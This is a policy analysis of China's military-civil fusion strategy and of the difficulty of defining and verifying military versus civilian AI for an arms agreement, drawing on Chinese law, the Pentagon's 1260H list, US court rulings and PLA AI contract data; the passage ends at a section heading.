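# Military-civil fusion and the problem of separating civilian from military AI in China

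## What military-civil fusion is and what it asks of Chinese firms

Military-civil fusion (MCF; 军民融合, *junmin ronghe*) is China's policy of joining its civilian and defence economies so that each can use the other's technology, people and facilities. Chinese leaders have pursued some version of the idea since the 1950s, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. It covers space, deep-sea research, logistics and emergency response as well as artificial intelligence. Abroad, the policy is best known for the disputed claim that it requires every Chinese company to hand its technology to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

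Suppose a treaty let its parties build AI for civilian use but limited AI for military use. Verifying it would mean gathering and judging evidence on whether each party keeps the agreement. Inspectors in China would have to tell a company's commercial work from its work for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), although the same engineers, machines and sometimes even the same model might serve both. They would probably start with the training run, the computation that produces an AI model from data. The size of a run is its compute, the amount of calculation it uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. An existing model can then be adapted to a task through fine-tuning, which is further, much smaller training. An army could therefore take a model that a company had trained for office work and fine-tune it to read satellite images.

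What verification could achieve in China depends partly on how many firms work with the PLA and whether they have a choice.

### From defence conversion to fusion

Civil-military integration is the sharing of technology, staff, facilities and money between defence and commercial industry, and it exists to some degree in any country. *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Bitzinger, Evron and Yang, 2021) describes three levels. A single plant can make both kinds of goods, a company can run separate production lines under one management, or a whole sector such as aerospace can draw on a common pool of research. Military-civil fusion (MCF) is China's policy for deepening this integration at home. The English terms cause some confusion because several scholars also translate 军民融合, the Chinese name for MCF, as "civil-military integration".

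The older Chinese slogan, 军民结合 (*junmin jiehe*, "military-civil integration"), dates from a 1957 guideline. Under Mao it remained mostly a slogan, and defence production competed with the civilian economy for steel and money. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford thesis, traces the change under Deng Xiaoping, who judged that the danger of war had receded and set arms factories to making civilian goods, a process known as defence conversion. By the end of the 1990s, civilian products made up over 80 percent of the defence sector's annual output. In 1979 the PLA's Engineering Corps also sent 20,000 troops to build the new special economic zone in Shenzhen. Ren Zhengfei, who came with the Corps, later founded Huawei.

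Conversion had already made it harder for outsiders to tell military firms from civilian ones. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics group, behaved enough like an ordinary business that one of its institutes formed a joint venture in 2005 with Harris, an American defence contractor. Kot reports that the venture made military-grade communications switches, among other products, for Chinese and Russian customers.

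In Deng's time, skills and technology flowed mostly from the military sector to the civilian one. The American victory in the 1991 Gulf War persuaded PLA strategists that future wars would depend on information technology, and by the 2000s China's civilian firms were developing it faster than its arms makers. In 2005 the State Council, China's cabinet, for the first time formally allowed firms outside the state sector to compete for defence research and manufacturing contracts. Hu Jintao adopted the word "fusion" in 2007, when he told the 17th Party Congress that China should follow a path of military-civil fusion "with Chinese characteristics".

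According to Lafferty, in *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms*, Xi announced in March 2015 that MCF would become a national strategy, and the Politburo ratified the decision a year later. Kot therefore dates the formal elevation to March 2016. In January 2017 the leadership created a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development, headed by Xi, and provinces set up their own commissions. That October the Communist Party wrote MCF into its constitution, and Xi told the 19th Party Congress that China would build an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". In a 2024 War on the Rocks analysis, Tobin, Goldman and Kurata explain the phrase as a system for mobilising all the resources of state and society to raise China's overall power. A fuller strategy outline followed in 2018, but the government never published the whole text.

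Lafferty attributes the policy largely to concerns about money and waste. Chinese analysts complained that military and civilian institutes were drawing separate grants for the same research, and that the defence budget alone could not pay for the weapons the PLA wanted. They also looked to the United States as the country they thought had gone furthest in joining the two sectors. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai emphasise the American example in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They argue that Xi raised the policy's rank because earlier versions had stalled, with state-owned arms conglomerates still dominating procurement and the PLA still having poor access to the most inventive part of the economy. Their account of why the campaign began is persuasive, but it leaves open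 how far the campaign has succeeded.

### Why officials stopped using the term

The premier's annual report to the legislature mentioned MCF every year from 2014 to 2019. Ho reported in the South China Morning Post at the time that the 2020 report did not. The term is also missing from the five-year plans of 2021 and March 2026, according to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, QOSHE's copy of Martinson's 2026 article in The Diplomat.

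Nearly everyone who has studied why Beijing retreated from the phrase "military-civil fusion" (MCF) attributes it to foreign pressure. During Donald Trump's first term, American officials cited MCF to justify visa bans, investment limits and warnings to Silicon Valley. Liza Tobin, Trump's China director at the National Security Council, told The Wire China (*China's Military-Civil Defusion*, 2024) that Washington chose to talk about the policy more: "We made it radioactive, and in their discourse, they went into retreat." Cheung's *National Strategic Integration* (2023) adds that Beijing had promoted MCF with trade fairs and open research, but censored the phrase in 2019 after seeing the reaction abroad.

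The term replacing MCF is "integrated national strategic system", which Xi also used in 2017. Cheung found that five major Chinese media and defence outlets used it in an average of fewer than 20 articles a year from 2017 to 2021, but in 127 articles in the first nine months of 2023. Xi had spoken about the idea to military delegates that March. Cheung considers the system a larger undertaking than MCF, covering economic planning, strategic reserves and preparation for war. Its first priority is joint innovation on strategic projects. National laboratories have a role in this work, and AI is among the fields the government has assigned to them. Official details remain scarce. Late in 2025, Party documents also began to favour "new quality combat forces", a term for joining emerging technology to military capability. Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization*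 links this term to the same integrated system.

Martinson thinks the policy did not change when the wording did. The Party constitution kept MCF in its 2022 revision, and Shandong's MCF commission was still operating in 2025. An appendix to Guangdong's plan for 2021 to 2025 lists a forthcoming provincial MCF plan that nobody outside has seen. In Qingdao, a "Joint Laboratory for Maritime MCF", which a civilian institute runs with the navy's Submarine Academy, took a blander name and kept working on undersea warfare. These cases show that the organisations outlasted the slogan, but they come mostly from marine science and provincial government and provide little evidence about commercial AI companies.

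The 2026 plan has a section on the subject. Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, calls it the section on military-civil fusion, which fits Martinson's finding if the label is Tang's own. The section promises "green channels", fast routes for the PLA to adopt advanced civilian technology. Tang reads the promise as a sign of trouble, since the PLA would not need special routes if it already had easy access to that technology. Liao and Arostegui reached a similar judgement in War on the Rocks in January 2026, arguing that a party-state system that rewards patronage over professional merit holds back both procurement reform and MCF.

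Companies and institutes once advertised their part in MCF, and foreign analysts could read the announcements. The term has since vanished. This is a problem for treaty negotiators because an inspector who searched for the term today would miss organisations that had only changed how they describe their work.

### What the policy offers firms

Most MCF policies and institutions exist to attract companies to defence work, which usually pays less than commercial work and involves more paperwork.

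Procurement is the most direct channel. In January 2015 the PLA opened a website to post what it wants to buy, so that firms without contacts in the arms industry could bid. Two years later the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, set up a "rapid response" unit in Shenzhen to find commercial technology and put it to military use on short deadlines. *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania, 2023), testimony to a US congressional commission, likens the unit to the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and lists drone swarms among its projects. The PLA also runs contests, including an annual one for unmanned ground vehicles that began in 2016.

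To develop or make advanced weapons, a company must hold a certificate for weapons research and production and satisfy secrecy rules. CNAS reports that only around 1,000 private firms held the certificate in 2016. When the report appeared in 2021, firms with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not qualify unless officials made an exception, which ruled out many of the country's best-known technology companies. The security firm Qihoo 360 gave up its American stock listing and relisted in China, apparently to show its loyalty. Zi Yang, one of Bitzinger's co-authors, argues that the secrecy system has deterred other private firms from taking part.

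The certificate is still a poor guide to which firms supply the PLA. Kot points out that civilian firms are well placed to sell off-the-shelf parts such as chips and processors, which the PLA can buy without revealing secrets about the systems they will go into. The same is often true of AI software. A company can therefore matter to the armed forces without a weapons licence. *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military* (Bresnick and McFaul, 2025) describes civilian innovation passing quickly into military systems, a trend that procurement records can measure better than licence counts.

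Since 2015, national and local authorities have also launched more than 35 investment funds for firms connected with MCF, with announced totals above $68.5 billion. CNAS warns that some funds appear not to have spent what they raised, some may have claimed more than they raised, and some may have passed the money back to the state arms companies that MCF was supposed to expose to competition. Two years later, Kania again cautioned that the sums announced may not match the sums invested.

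Shared laboratories matter more for inspection because they put military and civilian researchers on the same problem, sometimes in the same building. The search company Baidu set up a joint laboratory with CETC that reportedly worked on AI for military command and control. Tianjin's local government founded an AI Military-Civil Fusion Innovation Center, which is associated with the city's National Supercomputing Center and has a partnership with the PLA's Academy of Military Science. Universities are more involved than companies. By CNAS's account, several hundred of them take military funding, teach military students, do defence research or host dedicated laboratories. Tsinghua University, one of the most prestigious in the country, does classified work.

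Local governments also provide industrial zones and associations that bring companies and military buyers together. An alliance in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, has about 600 members, and the island province of Hainan has a zone for deep-sea technology. Membership of such a body shows that a firm is interested in defence business, but not that it has won any.

The available estimates suggest that few private Chinese firms do defence work. Chinese experts estimate that 2 percent of private high-tech firms did so in 2019, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. Kot, drawing on official sources, puts the share at under 3.5 percent of the relevant civilian enterprises in 2016. The two estimates have different denominators, both are old, and neither is specific to AI. They are still enough to show that not every Chinese firm was working for the PLA by the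 end of the 2010s.

The largest companies have particular reason to be cautious about working for the PLA. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei all have business or ambitions abroad, and visible military work can lose them customers there or put them on the 1260H list, the Pentagon's register of "Chinese military companies". These risks also give them a reason to keep quiet about any such work they do.

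### What the law can compel

American officials have often described MCF as compulsory. Vice President Mike Pence said in October 2019 that the law required all firms operating in China, including foreign ones, to share their technology with the PLA. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told a Silicon Valley audience in January 2020 that they must do so "under penalty of law". Martinson likewise wrote in a 2026 article that the policy requires firms, research bodies and individuals in China to take part in work that supports the military.

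Kania and Laskai found no law on military-civil fusion (MCF). The amendment that the investor Peter Thiel attributed to China's constitution was in the Communist Party's constitution, which binds Party members and only lists MCF among seven strategies to carry out. The legislature put a law to promote MCF on its agenda in 2012 and had a draft by the autumn of 2018, but the draft then made little progress. Chinese specialists complained that MCF lacked a legal basis and that unsettled questions, such as who would own the resulting intellectual property, were holding it back.

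What China does have is a set of broad security laws, and they differ in what they ask and when.

The National Security Law of 2015 is the vaguest of the relevant laws. Article 11 gives citizens, companies and other organisations "duties and obligations to safeguard national security", and the Party counts the economy and science as part of national security. The article does not name any technology or set out a procedure for transferring it.

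Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. An agency could plausibly use these provisions to demand a company's data, or access to a model the company already runs. They are a weaker basis for ordering a company to spend two years building a targeting system for the army, because weapons development would be hard to describe as intelligence work.

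The National Defence Law comes closest to the subject. Article 9 of the 1997 version provided for rewards for those who contribute to defence and legal consequences for anyone who "refuses to perform national defense obligations". Under the law, which the legislature revised in 2020, citizens and organisations should also assist the armed forces in training, combat readiness and operations. A broad reading of that could cover an AI company. CNAS observes that the clause on refusal had been in force for over two decades but had brought few private firms into defence work, which suggests that officials either did not use it for that purpose or could not make it work.

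The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 grants the strongest power of the four laws, but applies in the narrowest circumstances. Article 54 allows governments from county level upwards to requisition civilian resources once the state has decided to mobilise and if its reserves fall short. Article 55 obliges owners to accept. The law defines those resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials, and provides for their return or for compensation. A data centre clearly fits this definition. It is less clear whether a trained model does, although a government that held the data centre would probably also hold the model stored in it. This may be the most important of the four laws for an arms agreement, because the army could lawfully take over a site in a crisis even if the site was wholly civilian when inspected.

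None of these statutes creates a standing duty to give all technology to the PLA, so Pence and Pompeo overstated the law, though their case was stronger as a description of the party-state's power. Kania and Laskai accept that the party-state needs no statute to take a technology it badly wants, and that a Chinese company cannot count on the courts or the press to defend it. In the shorter piece that accompanied the report, CNAS's *A Sharper Approach to China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy Begins by Dispelling Myths* (2021), they add that Chinese companies have several times acquired sensitive technology and quietly passed it to the military. Tobin sees consent as the contrast with America, where a firm can opt out, whereas foreign companies in China sometimes find that others have used their inventions without asking.

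The opposing argument is that coercion works poorly at scale. A modern weapon has thousands of suppliers, and officials can seize an invention more easily than they can order engineers to be inventive. Companies also resist or delay. The ride-hailing company Didi answered the internet regulator's demand for user data with paper printouts, and Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring scheme. These examples date from before 2021 and involve civilian regulators, and a firm might be more reluctant to defy the army. Kot documents how much Xi has tightened control over private business: the financier Xiao Jianhua disappeared from a Hong Kong hotel in 2017, the oil magnate Ye Jianming was detained in 2018, and in February 2025 Xi told the heads of leading technology companies to "have ambition to serve the country".

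On this evidence, the state can compel firms to cooperate but does so selectively, and it relies mainly on incentives. Kania still held that view in 2023, when she called forced transfer feasible but unlikely to serve as a systematic method. The low participation figures support her view, but they would also be low if the state compelled only the few firms whose technology it most wanted, and a leading AI developer could well be one of those.

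Some technology reaches the PLA by neither route. Unitree, a Chinese maker of walking robots, said in August 2025 that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made every military modification to its machines. A 2026 analysis in War on the Rocks largely accepts this statement. The robots reached the armed forces without a direct order to Unitree, a classified contract or the company's consent, so an inspector reading its contracts and correspondence might find nothing wrong.

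## Where the line between civilian and military AI could be drawn

Whether Unitree's robots count as military depends on whether they are classified by the maker's intention or by the army's use. The same problem applies to AI models. An agreement limiting military AI would have to define military work by who does it, what they intend it for, what the resulting model can do, or how people eventually use it.

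### Four possible tests

An actor test counts AI work as military if the armed forces or the defence industry own the organisation doing it, pay for the work, or are closely associated with that organisation. The evidence is in share registers, contracts, licences and joint-laboratory agreements. Much of it exists before anyone trains a model, so this is probably the easiest test to apply. It misclassifies some work because one organisation can do several kinds. In 2022 Chinese officials approved a drug study for Novo Nordisk, a Danish pharmaceutical company, at the PLA General Hospital, according to records discussed by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). If that hospital trained a model to read heart scans, the model would count as military because the PLA owns the hospital, though few negotiators would want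 to forbid it.

A purpose test classifies work by what the people who commission or direct it intend at the time. The work is military if they mean the result to perform a military function, such as choosing targets, analysing intelligence or designing weapons. To establish intent, inspectors would need specifications, budget requests, internal messages and interviews with engineers. Training data can also help, since there are few civilian reasons to train a model on radar returns from warships, but many to train one on ordinary text and computer code. The test fails for the office-work model that an army later fine-tunes to read satellite images. An inspector who had read every document from the original training run would have correctly classified it as civilian, but this would not have prevented the army's later use. Documents can also mislead, since an institute that has dropped "military-civil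 fusion" from its name could just as easily reword a project proposal.

Under a capability test, a model is military if it can do specified tasks of military value at or above a set level, regardless of who built it or why. Inspectors would need access to the model or test results from someone they trust, and the parties would have to agree on the tasks and the passing score. Testers should also fine-tune the model, since a little further training can bring out abilities that the original lacked. Developers could not evade this test with front companies or careful paperwork. But general-purpose models are useful to nearly everyone. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital protect its network and an army break into one. A low threshold would therefore classify much of the commercial industry as military, while a high one could miss a small model that only identifies ships in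 drone footage.

A use test classifies a model as military once the armed forces, or a contractor working for them, use it for a military function. Proof would come from deployment records, software found inside military systems, or observation of exercises. This test is close to what most people mean by "military AI", but it would count a finished targeting model that the army keeps in reserve for a crisis as civilian until the army used it. It also makes a developer's status depend on what others do with its models. Some companies publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and an army can then download a copy without the company knowing.

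Combining the four tests helps less than one might hope. If meeting any one of them made a project military, the treaty would produce the false alarms of all four. If a project had to meet all of them, a government could avoid the military label by making the project fail whichever test was easiest to fail, usually the actor test.

### Strategic projects

A strategic project is a state-backed AI effort meant to win a decisive national advantage, whether or not the armed forces run it. Such a project could look civilian under both the actor test and the purpose test.

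Suppose a science ministry gives a private laboratory the chips and electricity for the largest training run in the country because it wants a system that can automate scientific research and raise productivity. The PLA has no contract with the laboratory and no staff there. An inspector would find no military owners, customers or aims, and the civilian aims might be sincere.

A rival government would still have good reason to fear this project more than a PLA contract for software that sorts maintenance records. If the system worked, the state that paid for it could use it for weapons design, codebreaking or cyberattack, and to build a better system before anyone else caught up. The state would gain this advantage by having the system, and the army might take no part until the end. A capability test could detect the danger earlier than a use test, but only if inspectors had access to the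 model, and perhaps only once training was far advanced.

The worry is plausible in China's case because MCF's successor gives priority to strategic projects. Negotiators could widen the actor test to count any state backing. That would cover the imagined laboratory, but also many subsidised manufacturers of batteries and solar panels. The United States has already tried a similar approach.

### The Pentagon's list

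The 1260H list applies an actor test, which Congress has widened several times. In 1998 Congress asked mainly for a list of companies that the PLA owned or controlled. By 2004 it had concluded that this missed firms engaged in military modernisation, and added companies with links to Chinese ministries or the defence industry. Section 1260H of the 2021 defence act introduced the category of "military-civil fusion contributor". In December 2024 Congress added companies "affiliated with" any of a longer list of state bodies, and defined affiliation as being "in close formal or informal association".

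To qualify, a company must do some commercial business, operate directly or indirectly in the United States, and fit one of two descriptions. The first covers companies that the PLA, the security services or certain civilian agencies own or control, along with their affiliates and agents. Three of those agencies recur throughout the list. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees technology and industrial policy, the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) manages the central government's holdings in state enterprises, and the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND) coordinates weapons research.

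The second description is a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base", which the statute defines as any entity that fits at least one of a set of categories. The Pentagon relied on the categories below in June 2026, when it published its reasons for designating each company in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026).

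| Category of contributor | Examples from the June 2026 list |
|---|---|
| Knowingly received state assistance through science, technology, research or industrial efforts tied to military industrial planning | Unitree, JA Solar |
| Affiliated with MIIT | Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, SenseTime |
| Affiliated with SASAC | Norinco Group, Inspur |
| Affiliated with SASTIND | CETC, the missile maker CASIC |
| Affiliated with the Ministry of State Security | Qihoo 360 |
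| Affiliated with the PLA | RoboSense, BOE |
| Located in, or affiliated with, a military-civil fusion enterprise zone | BYD, Hesai |
| Holds a military production licence | Geosun |

The 2021 text also covered companies that receive policy guidance from SASTIND, advertise on military procurement platforms, or are defined as defence enterprises by China's State Council. It let the Secretary of Defense add others he thought appropriate.

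The list began with 47 entities and had 134 by January 2025, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Department Of War Expands Section 1260H List* (2026). The update of 8 June 2026 took it to 188. Most of the growth came from subsidiaries of companies already on the list: Mondaq's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities To The 1260H List* (2026) counts 48 of them among the additions, and 17 new parent companies. The Pentagon removed ten entities that it had found no longer operated in the United States. (These figures would give 189, so somebody has counted one entity differently.)

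The Pentagon gave little justification for the best-known additions to its list. It called Alibaba and Baidu fusion contributors, citing their affiliation with MIIT, and gave the same reason for the electric-car maker BYD, along with a link to a fusion zone. It did not explain what these affiliations involved. A large Chinese technology company could hardly avoid dealing with the ministry that oversees its industry, so a loose reading of "affiliated" would cover most of the sector.

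The Pentagon put Unitree on its list partly because the company "knowingly received assistance" through its designation as a "Little Giant". *Pentagon adds Alibaba, others to list of Chinese companies* (CBS News) describes this as a state title for small or medium-sized firms that are highly innovative and important to China's supply chains. The Pentagon also found that SASAC indirectly owns part of Unitree. The only reasons the Pentagon gave for listing JA Solar, a solar-panel maker, were two such titles, "Little Giant" and "Single Champion".

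None of these reasons concerns a particular product, which limits the list's usefulness for an AI agreement. The list covers all of Alibaba, including its shopping sites as well as its AI models. A treaty that barred listed companies from large training runs would stop much of China's commercial AI development, and if it exempted unlisted companies, it would not cover DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, which the June notice does not name. DeepSeek's absence from the list does not show that it has no military ties, because the Pentagon may have lacked evidence or may not have established that DeepSeek operates in the United States.

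It is also unclear whether the list depends only on evidence about the companies. On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon published an updated version and had it withdrawn about an hour later. When Pharma Manufacturing asked why, a duty officer replied that there was nothing to announce (*Pentagon adds WuXi AppTec to list of 'Chinese military companies'*). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found the June list almost identical, except that it kept two memory-chip makers, Yangtze Memory Technologies and ChangXin Memory Technologies, which the February version appeared to have dropped. The June list came out a few weeks after Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing. Diplomacy might explain the delay, but nobody has published proof of that.

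### What happened when judges read the evidence

In three rulings in August 2026, American courts examined how well the Pentagon could support its classifications. The rulings are useful to anyone designing an inspection system, because outsiders seldom see the evidence behind such classifications.

WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies, sued within days of its listing. The Pentagon had published one sentence about the company. The reasoning behind that sentence was in an internal report dated 29 May, which WuXi first saw during the lawsuit. According to the report, a fund belonging to AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, held 5.32 percent of WuXi. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called this "flat-out wrong". The sources showed instead that WuXi shares made up 5.32 percent of the fund's portfolio. By WuXi's calculation, the fund's holding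 was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001 percent of the company.

The rest of the Pentagon's case relied on a Chinese government table of approved medical studies. The Pentagon had described the studies as WuXi's partnerships with universities supervised by SASTIND and with the PLA General Hospital, but the table named WuXi or its subsidiaries only as a third-party laboratory. In one entry, the University of Michigan had applied to run a study at a hospital affiliated with Peking University, one of the institutions the Pentagon had cited against WuXi. The judge observed that the Pentagon's reasoning would make Michigan a Chinese military company too.

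On 7 August he blocked WuXi's listing while the case continued, without deciding whether the company belonged on the list. The Pentagon removed WuXi in a notice dated 10 November but kept the right to list it again on other grounds, as Bureaucracy Times reported in *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026). That leaves 187 entities on the list if nothing else has changed.

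The judge also doubted whether the statute allows a finding of "indirect" affiliation, though he did not settle the question. Much of the list could depend on the answer. For example, the Pentagon's only published reason for listing Tencent is that the company is "indirectly affiliated with the PLA".

DJI, the drone maker, has been on the list since 2022 and fared worse. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the appeals court in Washington accepted that DJI had received assistance from China's military planning apparatus. The evidence was a state title, "National Enterprise Technology Center", which DJI shared with more than 1,600 others. A news article had described the subsidies and tax breaks that came with the title, and the judges thought it reasonable to infer that DJI was receiving them. DJI objected that Volkswagen and Nissan held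 the same title and were not on the list, but the court did not require the Pentagon to compare the companies.

The appeals court did send back one finding, that DJI "contributes" to China's defence industry, because the Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation. A lower court may now examine the classified version. Garcia left open whether the law requires a separate finding of this kind, since both sides had assumed that it does. If it does, the Pentagon will have to look at what a company supplies and to whom. Otherwise, it can list a company as military for fitting a category, such as receiving a tax break, with no evidence that the company ever made anything for an army.

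Four days later the same court ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. In Garcia (2026), *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, the court held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai its unclassified evidence and let the company reply before finalizing the listing. The Pentagon had argued that companies warned in advance could spin off assets or hide their owners. The court found no specific reason to expect that of Hesai, which already knew it was a target. However, the court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrects its procedure.

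Treaty inspectors would also have to choose whether to show a company the evidence against it. If WuXi had seen the evidence, it could have quickly corrected the mistake about the fund, but a company with something to hide could use the warning to conceal it.

### How many companies each approach catches

Other ways of identifying defence-linked firms in China give very different totals. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found 1,560 winners of public PLA contracts related to AI in 2023 and 2024. At the end of 2019, about 22,000 private firms held licences for defence work.

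The three counts measure different things. Entities on the Pentagon's list had to operate in some way in the United States, and the 188 listed in June 2026 include shipping lines, chemical companies and many subsidiaries of the same few groups. The contract winners had sold something related to AI to the PLA, which is closer to what treaty negotiators would need to know, but public records leave out secret contracts and sales through intermediaries. The licences cover private firms in all kinds of defence work, most of it presumably unrelated to AI, and a firm can hold one without winning any business. Their total is also far above the roughly 1,000 private firms that held weapons certificates in 2016, so it probably includes other kinds of permit.

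The licence figure is still relevant to negotiators because it shows that Chinese authorities already decide, company by company, which private firms may do certain defence work, and keep records of those decisions. China therefore has an administrative line between civilian and military business, even if foreigners cannot readily see it. Geosun, a navigation technology company, appears to be the only company in the Pentagon's June notice listed on the basis of a military production licence. This suggests that American officials either can identify few licence holders or find other grounds easier to prove.

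If Beijing shared its register under an agreement, inspectors would have a far better starting point than the 1260H list. But the register would omit companies that sell ordinary software to the PLA without a licence, and it would not show which of a licensed company's models were military.

### Alibaba and DeepSeek

American officials have accused both Alibaba and DeepSeek of helping the PLA, and have published little that would let anyone else check.

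In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said that DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry, and that the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Reuters could not independently verify the procurement data.

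In November 2025 the Financial Times described a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave the PLA technical support for operations against targets in the United States. The newspaper could not verify the allegation. When the Pentagon listed Alibaba seven months later, its published reasons were an affiliation with MIIT and an indirect one with SASAC. It claimed an affiliation with the PLA for Tencent but not for Alibaba. The listing therefore does not confirm the memo, though the government may hold classified evidence that it chose not to use or describe.

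Alibaba denies any military ties and has sued to leave the list. On 26 October 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the government to stop penalising Pentagon contractors for sharing lobbyists with Alibaba (The Straits Times, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). The company remains on the list. According to Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026), the judge wanted to examine the Pentagon's evidence before ruling on the listing, so no court has yet assessed that evidence.

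Under the Pentagon's version of the actor test, Alibaba counts as military and DeepSeek does not, although the more specific public allegation of providing services to PLA institutions concerns DeepSeek. If the official's account to Reuters is right, a test that required proof of a military customer might reverse the result.

The purpose test gives no clear answer for either company. Both build general-purpose models and offer them to the public, and Alibaba describes its business as retail, logistics and enterprise technology. American officials have published no document showing that either company trained a model for a military function. Such evidence, if it exists, would probably be in a PLA contract or a company's internal files, which outsiders cannot see.

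The capability test is the easiest to carry out, because both companies have released models whose weights anyone can download and examine. But skill at writing code or summarising documents is useful to an army's staff for the same reasons it is useful to an insurance company's. If this usefulness makes DeepSeek's models military, comparable American models are military as well.

The use test has the most public evidence behind it, at least for DeepSeek. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had presented a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's AI. That is a military use if Norinco described its product truthfully. It does not show that DeepSeek helped, because Norinco's engineers could have downloaded the public model themselves. The 150 procurement records leave the same doubt, because a contractor can name DeepSeek in a bid and install the model on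 its own machines without contacting the company. An inspector would need to know who signed each contract and who did the work.

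## How closely civilian and defence AI work are joined

The PLA publishes notices naming the winners of some of its AI contracts. These notices are the most direct public evidence of how far civilian firms and universities supply military AI in China, and they suggest that a great many do. Two studies using patents and other indicators found that China's civilian and defence sectors are much less closely joined than America's. These findings are compatible because a country can have many links between the two sectors and still gain little from each one.

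### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study for the Georgetown centre CSET, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched procurement documents for a long list of Chinese keywords, used a language model to classify each candidate, and read the document themselves when the two methods gave different results. They defined "AI-related" broadly to include drones, virtual-reality trainers, data collection and hardware that could run AI, as well as language and vision models, so many of the contracts are for something other than an AI model.

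The notices list 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations where the subsidiaries disclosed the link. They sorted the winners into three types based on how each organisation describes itself: state-owned enterprises, which report state ownership; nontraditional vendors, which are companies that do not; and research institutions, which are mostly universities.

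| Type of supplier | Organisations with two or more awards | Contracts won | Disclosed value | Average disclosed contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |

(The number of state-owned enterprises follows by subtraction. Their number of contracts is an estimate from the average value and the share of notices that give no price.)

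Nontraditional vendors won almost half of the contracts in the table, more than any other group, but state-owned enterprises won 63 percent of the disclosed value, compared with 26 percent for nontraditional vendors. More than half of the state-owned enterprises' total, $132.9 million, went to their research institutes and laboratories. The electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, more than any other state-owned enterprise.

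The table leaves out 1,222 organisations that won a single contract each, which the researchers did not sort by type. Notices across the whole dataset disclose $535.5 million, so about $148 million must have gone to these single-contract winners. Most of them are probably nontraditional vendors, since three-quarters of the repeat winners with fewer than ten contracts are. If all of that money went to nontraditional vendors, their share of the total would reach 47 percent, slightly more than the state firms' 45 percent. State-owned enterprises clearly earn the most among repeat winners, but may not across all of the PLA's public AI buying.

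About a quarter of the notices give no price. The price is missing from 36 percent of research institutions' contracts, compared with just over 20 percent for the other two types. If the unpriced contracts were worth as much on average as the priced ones, each type's share of the money would barely change. But buyers may be more likely to withhold the price of sensitive work, and outsiders cannot check whether they do.

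The dataset also contains no classified contracts, and $535.5 million over two years is a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The PLA advertises contracts openly, in part to reach companies it does not already know, while established arms makers have the clearances for secret work. Private firms may therefore play a smaller role in military AI as a whole than the public notices suggest.

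The PLA published 1,039 AI-related contract award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about a fifth. Their disclosed value grew more slowly, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. A set of notices from early 2023 is missing, so comparing the two full years would be unreliable.

McFaul and colleagues also found that nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts on which they appear as bidders, and state-owned enterprises won 63 percent. The researchers think this challenges the idea that state firms face little competition. The evidence is weak, because a notice lists no more than three bidders and some record purchases from a single supplier without competition. Companies that didn't bid because they expected to lose do not appear in the data.

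Even a small defence contract can be worth having, because it may lead to invitation-only work with higher margins than a firm could earn in the civilian market. The common complaint that defence work pays badly may therefore be less true for firms that win more work after their first sale.

It is unclear whether MCF brought these suppliers in, and the researchers make no claim about the cause. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, including 73 between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was making the policy a national strategy. But Chinese technology companies in general were also growing rapidly in those years, and many of these firms might have sought military customers anyway.

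### Suppliers with a foot in both sectors

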